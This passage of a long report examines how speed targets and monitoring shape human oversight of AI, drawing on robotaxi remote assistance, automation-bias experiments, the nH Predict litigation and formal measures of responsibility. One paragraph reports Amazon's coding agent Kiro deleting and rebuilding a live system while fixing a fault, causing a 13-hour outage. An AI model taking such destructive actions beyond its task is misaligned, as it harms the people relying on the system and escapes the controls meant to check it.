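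Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company. According to ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, they asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

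Business groups objected to the reasoning as well as the amount. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) that the verdict would require manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The objection is serious because a jury that knows how a crash happened can easily think of a feature that would have prevented it. The objection is weaker when investigators recommended the feature two years before the crash. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in July, so the 33 per cent figure may not stand.

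### Robotaxis and the people who watch from elsewhere

Uber is again testing automated cars, this time with nobody in the driver's seat. The driverless tests began in the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2026 with the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro, and the three companies expect to open the service to the public in early 2027. Gil (2026) reports in *Uber’s Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area* that they originally planned for at least 20,000 vehicles over six years.

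Humans still oversee robotaxis that have no operator in the car. Robotaxi companies have used several kinds of overseer, and employers can measure different things about each.

| Role | What the person can do | What an employer can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety operator in the driver's seat | Steer or brake at any moment | Gaze, hands on the wheel, takeovers |
| Safety monitor in the passenger seat | Stop the car, but usually not steer it | Gaze, use of the stop control |
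| Remote assistant | Answer the car's questions or suggest a path | Response time, number of requests, accuracy of answers |
| Remote driver | Steer and brake over a data connection | Attention, driving inputs, delay in the connection |

Tesla put safety monitors in the passenger seat when it launched its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025. Remote assistants have less direct control than these monitors. When the driving software can't interpret something, such as a lane that may be closed, it sends an assistant video and a request for guidance. The assistant replies, but the software keeps driving the car. As with Amazon's camera reviewers, the software selects which cases the assistant sees, so the assistant can't correct errors it makes with high confidence.

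The company that runs the service may employ the assistants or hire them through a contractor, possibly in another country. Where three partners are involved, as in the Bay Area, the contracts should settle who trains the assistants, sets their targets and keeps the recordings. If a contractor's pay depends on quick replies, assistants have the same reason to rush as a moderator with a quota, and a wrong answer could send a car into moving traffic.

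Response times depend on staffing as much as on the assistant's speed. Suppose one assistant covers 20 cars, each of which asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. The assistant is busy for ten minutes an hour. But if a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and all 20 cars ask at once, the last one waits 19 minutes. The assistant's logged response times would look terrible that day, although the company chose how many cars the assistant covered.

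Roadworks may also leave many cars needing help at the same place. On 17 November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported an order that took Waymo's robotaxis off the state's freeways. The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. To judge whether any remote assistant shared responsibility for such an encounter, an investigator would need to know whether the car asked for help, what the assistant could see and how long they had to answer.

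Crash reports rarely settle those questions. US companies have to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, on a form that records whether the operator was in the vehicle, remote or absent. That category does not show whether a remote assistant had just approved a manoeuvre, or how many other cars they were handling. The written description of the crash might, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act instead makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives itself.

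In Tempe, investigators could time Vasquez's last look at the road to within about a second because a camera in the car filmed her. For a remote assistant, the equivalent evidence is a copy of the assistant's screen, the car's question and the assistant's answer, all timed by the same clock as the car's data. The company would have to decide before the crash to keep these records, along with the staffing records.

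## How monitoring changes the quality of oversight

A remote assistant who knows the company times every answer will probably answer faster. The answers may get worse, depending on what the assistant gives up to save time. Economists have a standard model of this trade-off, which can be used with a little algebra to work out when an overseer who cares only about their own record will reject an AI system's decision.

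### When an employer can measure speed but not care

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, which the tests don't measure. In the model both groups can be right, because pay for a measured task affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

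Suppose someone who reviews AI decisions can put effort into speed, which the employer measures, and into careful checking, which it can't measure. The employer pays a bonus, α, for each unit of measured speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus is:

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on speed, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on checking. The C terms describe the strain on the reviewer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly each kind of effort gets harder as the reviewer does more of it, and C₁₂ shows how much harder one kind becomes when the reviewer does more of the other. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the reviewer dislikes risk (r).

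The numerator matters most for oversight. It is the value of the extra speed minus the value of the lost checking, because C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of checking that the reviewer drops for each extra unit of effort on speed. Suppose a unit of speed is worth 1, a unit of checking is worth 3, and each unit of speed displaces half a unit of checking. The numerator is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the employer should pay no speed bonus and might even penalise speed, as Amazon's signal for items stored in under 1.25 seconds could do. But if concentration makes someone both faster and more careful, C₁₂ is negative and a speed bonus also improves the checking.

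Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a more extreme case, in which a worker can move attention freely between two tasks and the work is worthless without the unmeasured one. The best contract then pays a fixed wage, because any bonus for the measured task, however small, would draw all the worker's attention to it. This result relies on people doing some work well without extra reward, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers may enjoy their work up to a point. This assumption seems reasonable for a nurse or a moderator who cares about users, but less so for someone already exhausted.

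Instead of dropping the bonus, an employer can measure quality better. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often monitor quality closely. The employer can also divide the work so that one person does the parts that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A moderation company might set a speed target for obvious spam and pay a fixed wage for appeals.

A speed target can sometimes be reasonable, though. Imagine an AI system that makes 180 decisions an hour and gets 9 wrong, and a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors in 20 seconds or 80 per cent in a minute. A reviewer who rushes through all 180 catches 3.6 errors an hour on average. One who checks only 60 carefully catches 2.4 and leaves the other 120 unchecked. Three careful reviewers would catch 7.2 errors, but would cost three times as much in wages. An employer that chooses one hurried reviewer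 to save two salaries has accepted 3.6 extra missed errors an hour, and it should be accountable for that choice even though the reviewer's name is on every decision.

### When it pays to override

An overseer with plenty of time still has to decide whether to act on a doubt. Let p be the overseer's estimate of the probability that the AI is wrong. If the overseer overrides the AI and a quality analyst judges the override mistaken, the overseer receives a penalty a. If the overseer accepts a wrong decision, they receive a penalty m, but only if someone traces the error, which happens with probability d.

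Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, since the penalty applies only if the AI was right. Accepting has an expected cost of pdm. A self-interested overseer therefore overrides when pdm is greater than (1 − p)a, which rearranges to:

p > a / (a + dm)

The table shows how sure the overseer must be when the two penalties are equal.

| Chance that someone traces a missed error (d) | Overriding pays if the AI's chance of being wrong is above |
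|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 2% | 98% |

In practice, d is likely to be low. An override is a visible disagreement that an analyst may look at the same day, while a wrongly accepted decision looks like any other accepted decision until someone complains or an audit happens to include it.

The people affected by the decision would want a much lower threshold for overriding it than a self-interested overseer would use. If a needless override does 1 unit of harm and a missed error does 9, the overseer should override whenever the chance of an error is above 10 per cent. But if both mistakes carry the same penalty and a missed error has a 10 per cent chance of being traced to the overseer, a self-interested overseer waits until the chance of an error is above 91 per cent. Between 10 and 91 per cent, the overseer lets the decision stand and may know that they should override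 it.

An employer could lower the threshold from 91 to 50 per cent by making the penalty for a missed error ten times as large as the penalty for a mistaken override. But chance would then decide which one overseer in ten is punished severely for a mistake that the other nine also made. It seems fairer to look for more of the missed errors, or to reward correct overrides. If each correct override earns a bonus b, the threshold becomes a / (a + b + dm). With b equal to each penalty and d still at 10 per cent, the threshold falls to about 48 per cent.

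So far the formula assumes that analysts always recognise a correct override. They may not, as in the moderation example where the reference label repeated the AI's mistakes. If analysts judge a correct override mistaken with probability q, the threshold becomes:

p > a / ((1 − q)a + dm)

If the penalties are equal, an overseer never gains by overriding the AI, even when certain it is wrong, whenever the share of correct overrides that are wrongly penalised (q) is greater than the share of missed errors that are traced (d). This would happen if analysts wrongly penalised 20 per cent of correct overrides and traced 10 per cent of missed errors. An employer can create this situation unintentionally by auditing disagreements more closely than agreements and using poor labels.

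The calculation treats p as known, although an overseer has to spend time finding it out, and a speed target penalises that time. It also gives every mistake the same penalty. Under a rule such as the London moderators' three low scores in a row, the first low score may have little effect, while the third may lead to dismissal. The calculation also ignores that many overseers can escalate a case instead of deciding it. The formula describes the pressure on overseers, but few of them know the values of a, m and d, and many will reject a harmful decision because they think that is right, whatever it does to their score.

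### What happens when people have to explain themselves

People who rely on an automated aid check less even when nobody is scoring them. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges were always right.

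The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while those without it missed 0.18. On another six events the aid recommended the wrong response, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the other instruments contradicted it. Students expected the aid to miss some events. They estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of them, but it announced 94 per cent.

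The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. An employer who looked only at the total would see an improvement and not know that people missed over 40 per cent of the events the aid failed to announce.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a similar simulation to test whether accountability helps. They made some students accountable for particular aspects of their performance. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This is good evidence for Sterz and colleagues' view that accountability can make overseers more careful. However, the students benefited from being accountable for getting things right, while most of the targets for warehouse reviewers and moderators also require speed.

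Professional pilots responded differently in *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making them accountable to the experimenters had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they worked with the automation, double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since careful pilots may simply feel more responsible.

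The two results may be compatible. Pilots already have to answer for the safety of an aircraft, so an experimenter's request may add little, while students in a simulation have no such duty until someone gives them one. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, notes that there is surprisingly little research on how the two interact, so it is hard to know whether a hurried moderator would respond more like the students or the pilots.

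*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock of research on accountability between people, concluded that only certain kinds of accountability encourage careful, self-critical thought. People are most likely to think this way if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience. The audience should have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their decision. People also shouldn't know which answer the audience prefers, because they could then often satisfy it by agreeing.

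An overseer who is scored on agreement with the AI knows which answer the employer prefers. An employer that wants careful checking could instead ask the overseer what evidence they looked at for a sample of decisions. The employer can then catch careless approvals even when the AI happened to be right, before anyone is harmed. It can also excuse a well-reasoned override that turns out to be wrong. In the formula, this makes carelessness easier to trace and lowers the penalty for an honest mistake.

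Asking overseers to explain too much can make their oversight worse. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people a set of AI suggestions to check. They varied the financial incentives, the quality of the first few suggestions, and whether people had to correct the errors they flagged. People who had to make the corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, because flagging an error meant a little more work.

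If every override, right or wrong, carries a burden k, the original threshold rises to (a + k) / (a + dm). With equal penalties and d at 10 per cent, a burden only a tenth as large as either penalty raises the threshold to 100 per cent. An employer that asks for explanations of overrides should therefore ask for explanations of approvals too.

These experiments show that accountability and extra work can change how carefully people check an automated system. But none of them put people under a quota like TikTok's, with their income at stake for months, so they can't show how large the effects would be for someone who fears dismissal.

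### naviHealth and the one per cent target

In one American health insurance case, the AI's prediction reportedly became the employees' target. Private Medicare Advantage plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Some members need weeks of nursing home care after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages these stays for insurers. Its nH Predict software compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long the patient will need to stay.

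In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated how naviHealth used these estimates. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the company gave case managers a target of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, later narrowed to 1 per cent. A news report in the AI Incident Database dates the first target to 2022 and the second to 2023. According to the Association's summary, when employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm.

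For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, an award entry for the series, describes the 1 per cent limit as an overall target, which would allow some longer stays if shorter ones balanced them. For 100 patients with predicted stays of 20 days each, the total could exceed the prediction by only 20 days, so one patient who needed three more weeks would put the total over the limit unless others left early. The entry adds that employees who did not follow the predictions almost exactly could lose their jobs.

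The employees could reportedly question an AI prediction while the company measured how closely they followed it. The published accounts don't establish whether software calculated individual scores or triggered any discipline. The case clearly shows pressure on people who work with an AI system, but managers rather than software may have monitored them.

Such a target counts an extended stay as a deviation even if the patient needs it, so q is 1 in the formula. Every correct override then carries the same penalty as a mistaken one, and overriding is in the employee's interest only when p is greater than a / (dm). Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed against a denial (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). If an appeal were the only way to trace a wrongly shortened stay, a self-interested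 employee would recommend more time only if the penalty for causing such a stay were more than 500 times the penalty for missing the target.

Appeals may be more common than that. Potter reports that people appealed against about 12 per cent of the prior authorisation denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2023. That figure includes many other kinds of care, but even at that rate the penalty for a shortened stay would have to be more than eight times as large. And an appeal can restore a patient's coverage without anyone asking which employee recommended ending it.

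The plaintiffs also allege that patients won about 90 per cent of the appeals. As with disputed moderation decisions, this figure covers only the cases that people chose to contest, so it is not the algorithm's error rate, though some people have called it that.

UnitedHealth disputes this account of how it uses nH Predict. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the algorithm is not used to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a stay but can't deny one. Only physicians called medical directors can deny a stay, and the company says they assess each patient individually under Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators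 and 122 medical directors. According to the company, the software helps staff and families plan for discharge.

Coordinators have some influence over denials in the process UnitedHealth describes. They use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay, although UnitedHealth says the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgment. At each review, they approve more time or refer the case to a medical director. A coordinator under pressure to match the prediction could schedule the review earlier or refer a doubtful case instead of approving it. That pressure could then affect which cases reach a physician, and when, even if the physician never sees the prediction.

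### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken's estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in November 2023. The plaintiffs' *Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used the 1 per cent target to limit employees' discretion to depart from nH Predict's predictions. A similar *Complaint* (2023) against Humana, which also used nH Predict, alleges that employees who departed from the predictions faced discipline and dismissal even if a patient needed more care.

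In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrode them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

The *Order* (2026) issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over performance evaluations and pay and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this kind of care. These records go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for its plans. The company objected that the early records were irrelevant, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins found that any change in employees' incentives after the company began using the software was directly relevant. The order also covers the internal board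 that reviews the company's use of AI.

Elkins cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth took over the reviews when the software was introduced, so it's unclear how much of the increase was due to the predictions, the targets or other policies. The personnel records could be more informative. If coordinators lost pay after extending stays for patients who clearly needed them, that would be strong evidence that the target discouraged good judgment. The public may never see such evidence, because the documents will not be publicly available, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

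The court has not yet certified a class. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denied most of the allegations and argued that certification would be inappropriate. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court extended a deadline for expert evidence and told both sides to propose extensions for the other deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

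### Monitoring that workers can challenge

In workplaces generally, electronic monitoring seems to do little for performance. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples with 23,461 participants. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. Siegel, König and Lazar reached similar conclusions the same year from 70 samples. In their analysis, monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance, 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction.

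These effects are small, since a correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress. But the averages combine very different arrangements, and a camera that nobody checks is unlikely to affect people in the same way as a score that can lead to their dismissal. The studies also cover only the upper layer. An unchanged performance figure might hide that people have moved effort from an unmeasured task to a measured one, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

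Ravid and colleagues also found that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was transparent and less invasive. Research in British call centres is consistent with this. For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (2026), Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 per cent of the agents were under constant voice recording, which typically includes software that analyses a call's sentiment. The representatives said the resulting scores could affect up to 40 per cent of variable pay.

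Call-centre agents who talk to customers aren't supervising AI, so this evidence applies only to the upper layer. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, whereas the software analyses all of them. A worker's overall score therefore depends less on which calls a supervisor happened to hear, and recurring problems are easier to find and training is easier to arrange. But some workers saw their scores drop without explanation. Several representatives suspected that the software was sensitive to accents or could disadvantage neurodivergent staff, although managers and suppliers usually said it analysed only the technical content.

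Workers felt less negative about the software where they could easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. Pannini and Benassi don't report whether those workers also handled calls better. Still, the same safeguard could affect an overseer's decisions. If a moderator can show that an override was right and have the score corrected, analysts penalise fewer correct overrides. That lowers q and makes it less risky for the moderator to act on a reasonable doubt.

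The manager who corrects these scores is also overseeing an AI system, the one that monitors the workers. According to Pannini and Benassi, many managers appeared to have only a limited understanding of how the software scored calls. They can still listen to the recording and judge the call themselves if they have time and are allowed to change the score. Some call centres offered these reviews on request, while workers in others found them hard to get.

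## How blame is divided after a failure

Monitoring can make an overseer less careful, but this isn't enough to determine who is to blame for a particular failure. Even the overseer may misjudge who is to blame, because people's sense of responsibility depends partly on how many options they seem to have.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten short flights in which the drone got into difficulty, and had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system greyed out actions it had classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one option. The last flight ended in a crash whatever they chose. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

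Overseers with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, with no significant difference among the larger sets. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less well. Responsibility ratings for the AI system shifted somewhat, but those for its developer did not change significantly.

Nobody could have prevented that last crash, so people with six options had no more control over it than people with one. But those with six felt more responsible, presumably because they thought another choice might have worked. A company could therefore give its overseers several useless buttons, and they might still blame themselves for a failure they couldn't prevent. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

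In the first nine flights, people with one option made the best decisions, while those with two or four did no better than those with six. An employer that cared only about accuracy might remove the choice altogether and keep the overseer in name only. The participants were novices with no job at stake, and no software scored them, so the experiment did not test the effect of monitoring overseers.

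### How outsiders assign blame

When a person and a machine both make a mistake, outsiders tend to blame the person more. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver was in control and the second driver could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. If the second driver overrode a correct decision, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. But if the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than the human, whichever of them had been in control.

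Participants blamed the machine less because it shared the job with a human. In one study, they gave a fully automated car and its manufacturer an average rating of 75.6 for blame and causal responsibility. The rating fell to 59.5 when a human was supposed to step in, although the machine had made the same mistake. Participants thought the human and the machine were equally competent, so doubts about the machine's ability don't explain the difference. The effect disappeared in another study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

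These were short invented stories, but real cases can have the same result. Prosecutors charged the operator in the Tempe crash and not Uber, but *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that the driving system had also failed to identify the victim.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar pattern in office work. In four studies, about 1,800 participants considered a mistake by a bank's lending team, such as discriminating against applicants, where it was unclear who was at fault. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system. Participants held the person more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, even when they had to imagine being that person. The studies were not preregistered, but the effect appeared in all four.

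Participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, which seems to account for the difference. They apparently assumed the person had been free to question or overrule the AI. That assumption could be badly wrong for an overseer whose pay depends on working fast, but an outsider who knows only that a human reviewed the decision has no reason to doubt it. None of these scenarios involved a speed target or a score, so it isn't known how much less people would blame the overseer if they knew about one.

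Workers may be more willing to blame management, at least when nobody has checked the AI's output. TRADESAFE, an American supplier of safety equipment, asked 514 workers in fields such as manufacturing and construction who was to blame when a faulty safety procedure drafted by an AI led to a serious injury (Tilo, 2026, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*). When nobody had reviewed the draft, 56 per cent blamed company leaders or the safety department, and only 9 per cent blamed the employee who had handled the document. When someone had reviewed it, 39 per cent blamed leaders or the safety department.

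Some of that blame may have moved to the reviewer. If so, a company benefits from having a reviewer even if that person had no time to read the draft. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that mandatory human review often shields companies from liability in this way. They also describe a case in which a company blamed a user for something the user could not have stopped. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a fault, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The permissions were a mistake, but Amazon also had a rule that two people must approve changes, and it had never applied that rule to AI agents.

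### Counting the changes that would have prevented the harm

Experiments show whom people blame, not whom they ought to blame. Some computer scientists start instead from what would have changed the outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of a cause as:

1 / (k + 1)

A cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the result is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

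The same calculation applies when there are three layers, as when an AI system approves a dangerous video, the overseer confirms the decision, and a monitoring system could have held back an approval this fast but did not. If correcting any one of these failures would have prevented the harm, k is 0 and each layer scores 1. The scores are not shares of a fixed total, so the other two layers' failures do not lower the overseer's score.

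In another case, the company could prevent the harm only if the AI system showed a warning, the monitoring system allowed enough time to read it, and the overseer acted on it. If all three failed, fixing just one would not have prevented the harm. The other two layers would have to work before the outcome depended on the overseer, so k is 2 and the overseer scores 1/3. Each of the other two layers also scores 1/3.

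When any one layer is enough to prevent harm, the formula gives less credit for success than blame for failure. If all three layers work, the safe outcome would depend on the overseer only if the other two failed, so the overseer scores 1/3 for it. If all three fail, the overseer scores 1 for the harm. Medsker and Virmani make a related complaint that moderators and annotators prevent many failures through their corrections, but the AI gets the credit for the reliability.

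Failures can get equal scores even when one matters more than the others. Suppose the target left so little time that a warning from the AI and a more careful overseer would not have been enough, even together, but either would have prevented the harm if the target had been slower. All three failures then score 1/2, although preventing the harm requires fixing the target and only one of the other two. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises this objection and uses the Shapley value instead. If the three failures are fixed one at a time, each failure's share is the fraction of possible orders in which fixing it finally prevents the harm. Fixing the target does so in four of the six orders and fixing each of the others does so in one, so the target gets 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

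*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) states that the original measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But the measure treats humans and machines alike, which the participants in Awad and colleagues' studies did not. People's judgments also depend on what they consider normal, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) refines the definition of cause to account for this. People may therefore pay less attention to a target that has been in place for years than to one moderator's unusual mistake.

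Chockler and Halpern calculate blame separately from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility they should expect to bear, given what they know before they act. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if none of them knows who has the bullet, and each thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

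The degree of blame helps to separate overseers from the people who set their targets. A moderator might think there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI is wrong about a video. If the moderator's check is decisive, approving the video without watching it carries a degree of blame of 0.05 for the harm it does. A manager might set the target for 1,000 such videos. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a harmful one that only a slower check would catch, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. The manager can't know which video it will be, but should expect the target to let at least one through.

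A manager might try to avoid blame by never finding out the error rate. Chockler and Halpern note that what someone should have known can matter more in a legal argument than what they did know. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for high blood pressure, although the danger is well documented.

### How much of the decision was the overseer's

Chockler and Halpern's measure applies to a single event. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate how much a person contributes on average over many decisions, which they consider more useful to someone designing a system. When the human has the final word, their formula is:

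Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the overseer's decision, Y is the AI's recommendation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who knows nothing about the case, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know the AI's recommendation. An overseer who always follows the AI scores 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the decision, and an overseer whose decisions are unrelated to the AI's recommendations scores 1.

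For example, an AI system might recommend removing half of all posts and keeping the other half, and an overseer might overrule 5 per cent of each kind of recommendation. The overseer's decisions are then also evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains is:

H(X | Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29

The overseer's share is therefore about 29 per cent. If a new speed target cuts overrides to 1 per cent, the share falls to about 8 per cent.

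Douer and Meyer applied the formula to an imaginary weapon system that identifies targets and needs a human's approval to fire. They assumed the human and the designers had the same priorities and the human used the weapon's advice rationally. When the weapon was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's share fell below 20 per cent. So an overseer can lose influence just because the AI improves. Douer and Meyer warn that companies and courts may still hold such a person fully responsible, and that the person may blame themselves for something they barely affected.

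A high score doesn't mean the oversight is good. An overseer who decided every case by tossing a coin would score 100 per cent, because knowing the AI's recommendation wouldn't help anyone predict the decision. The model also leaves out time, so it can't predict the effect of a speed target. An employer would have to measure overrides before and after introducing one.

Both measures omit much of what a monitoring system changes. Douer and Meyer consider whether the overseer makes the final decision on a case, but neither formula distinguishes someone who can change a target from someone who has to meet it. Chockler and Halpern deal with knowledge only in their separate measure of blame, while Douer and Meyer's weapon example assumes that the overseer knows how reliable the automation is. Neither formula includes pay, so a moderator who would lose a bonus for checking properly gets the same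 score as one who would lose nothing.

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. Their formula can also give a monitoring system a score of 1, although blaming software achieves little. Someone then has to decide whether to blame the manager who chose the target, the software's supplier or nobody.

### Is anyone responsible?

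Philosophers disagree about whether a failure involving AI can leave nobody responsible. Their positions are easier to compare using the earlier example of the moderator. The company's managers chose a speed target without testing how many errors it would cause, and monitoring software has warned the moderator twice this week for being slow. The moderator spends 20 seconds on a video that encourages self-harm and confirms the AI system's decision to approve it. The harmful part comes later in the video, and a viewer is hurt.

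Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as a case where the people involved bear less responsibility under leading theories than strong intuitions suggest someone should bear. By this definition, a gap can exist even if somebody is partly responsible.

The argument that the gap is real follows Matthias. The moderator had no time to find the harmful part, the engineers could not predict how a system that learns from data would classify this video, and the managers never saw it. Each can truthfully say that they did not control what happened. This argument is fairly convincing about the AI's error but much less so about the failure to catch it. Although a learning machine may be unpredictable, the managers only had to foresee that some harmful videos would get through, and it is not hard to predict that people in a hurry will miss things.

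Matthias has since put more weight on power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule". If he is right, the AI may be less of a difficulty in the moderator's case than getting a large company to answer for its targets.

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a gap. As Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, there is no gap if people can trace responsibility for the harm to someone. If they can't, and it isn't fitting to blame a machine, then the demand that somebody be responsible was mistaken, so there is still no gap. In this case, people can trace responsibility to the managers fairly easily. Where they can't trace it to anyone, Tigard's answer may be logically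 sound, but it would be little comfort to the injured viewer, who may want an explanation and compensation as well as someone to blame. A report for the European Commission, which Danaher also describes, treats these as separate gaps, so a company that pays the viewer without explaining the target has closed only one of them.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an AI system can't be responsible, but they regard people's complaints about it as useful evidence of what went wrong. When people say they couldn't change the system's decisions, Killoran and Park call this "diminished control" and take it as a sign that an institution has relied too heavily on automation. If several moderators said this about their monitoring software, an investigator would have good reason to look at who had configured it.

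Other philosophers trace responsibility to the people who direct a machine. Sven Nyholm, in Danaher's summary, compares them to people who supervise and direct other humans and can be responsible for what those humans do. The comparison works well with one supervisor and one machine. In a three-layer arrangement, it could lead us to hold the wrong person responsible, because the moderator formally supervises the AI but the managers decide how much supervising the moderator can do.

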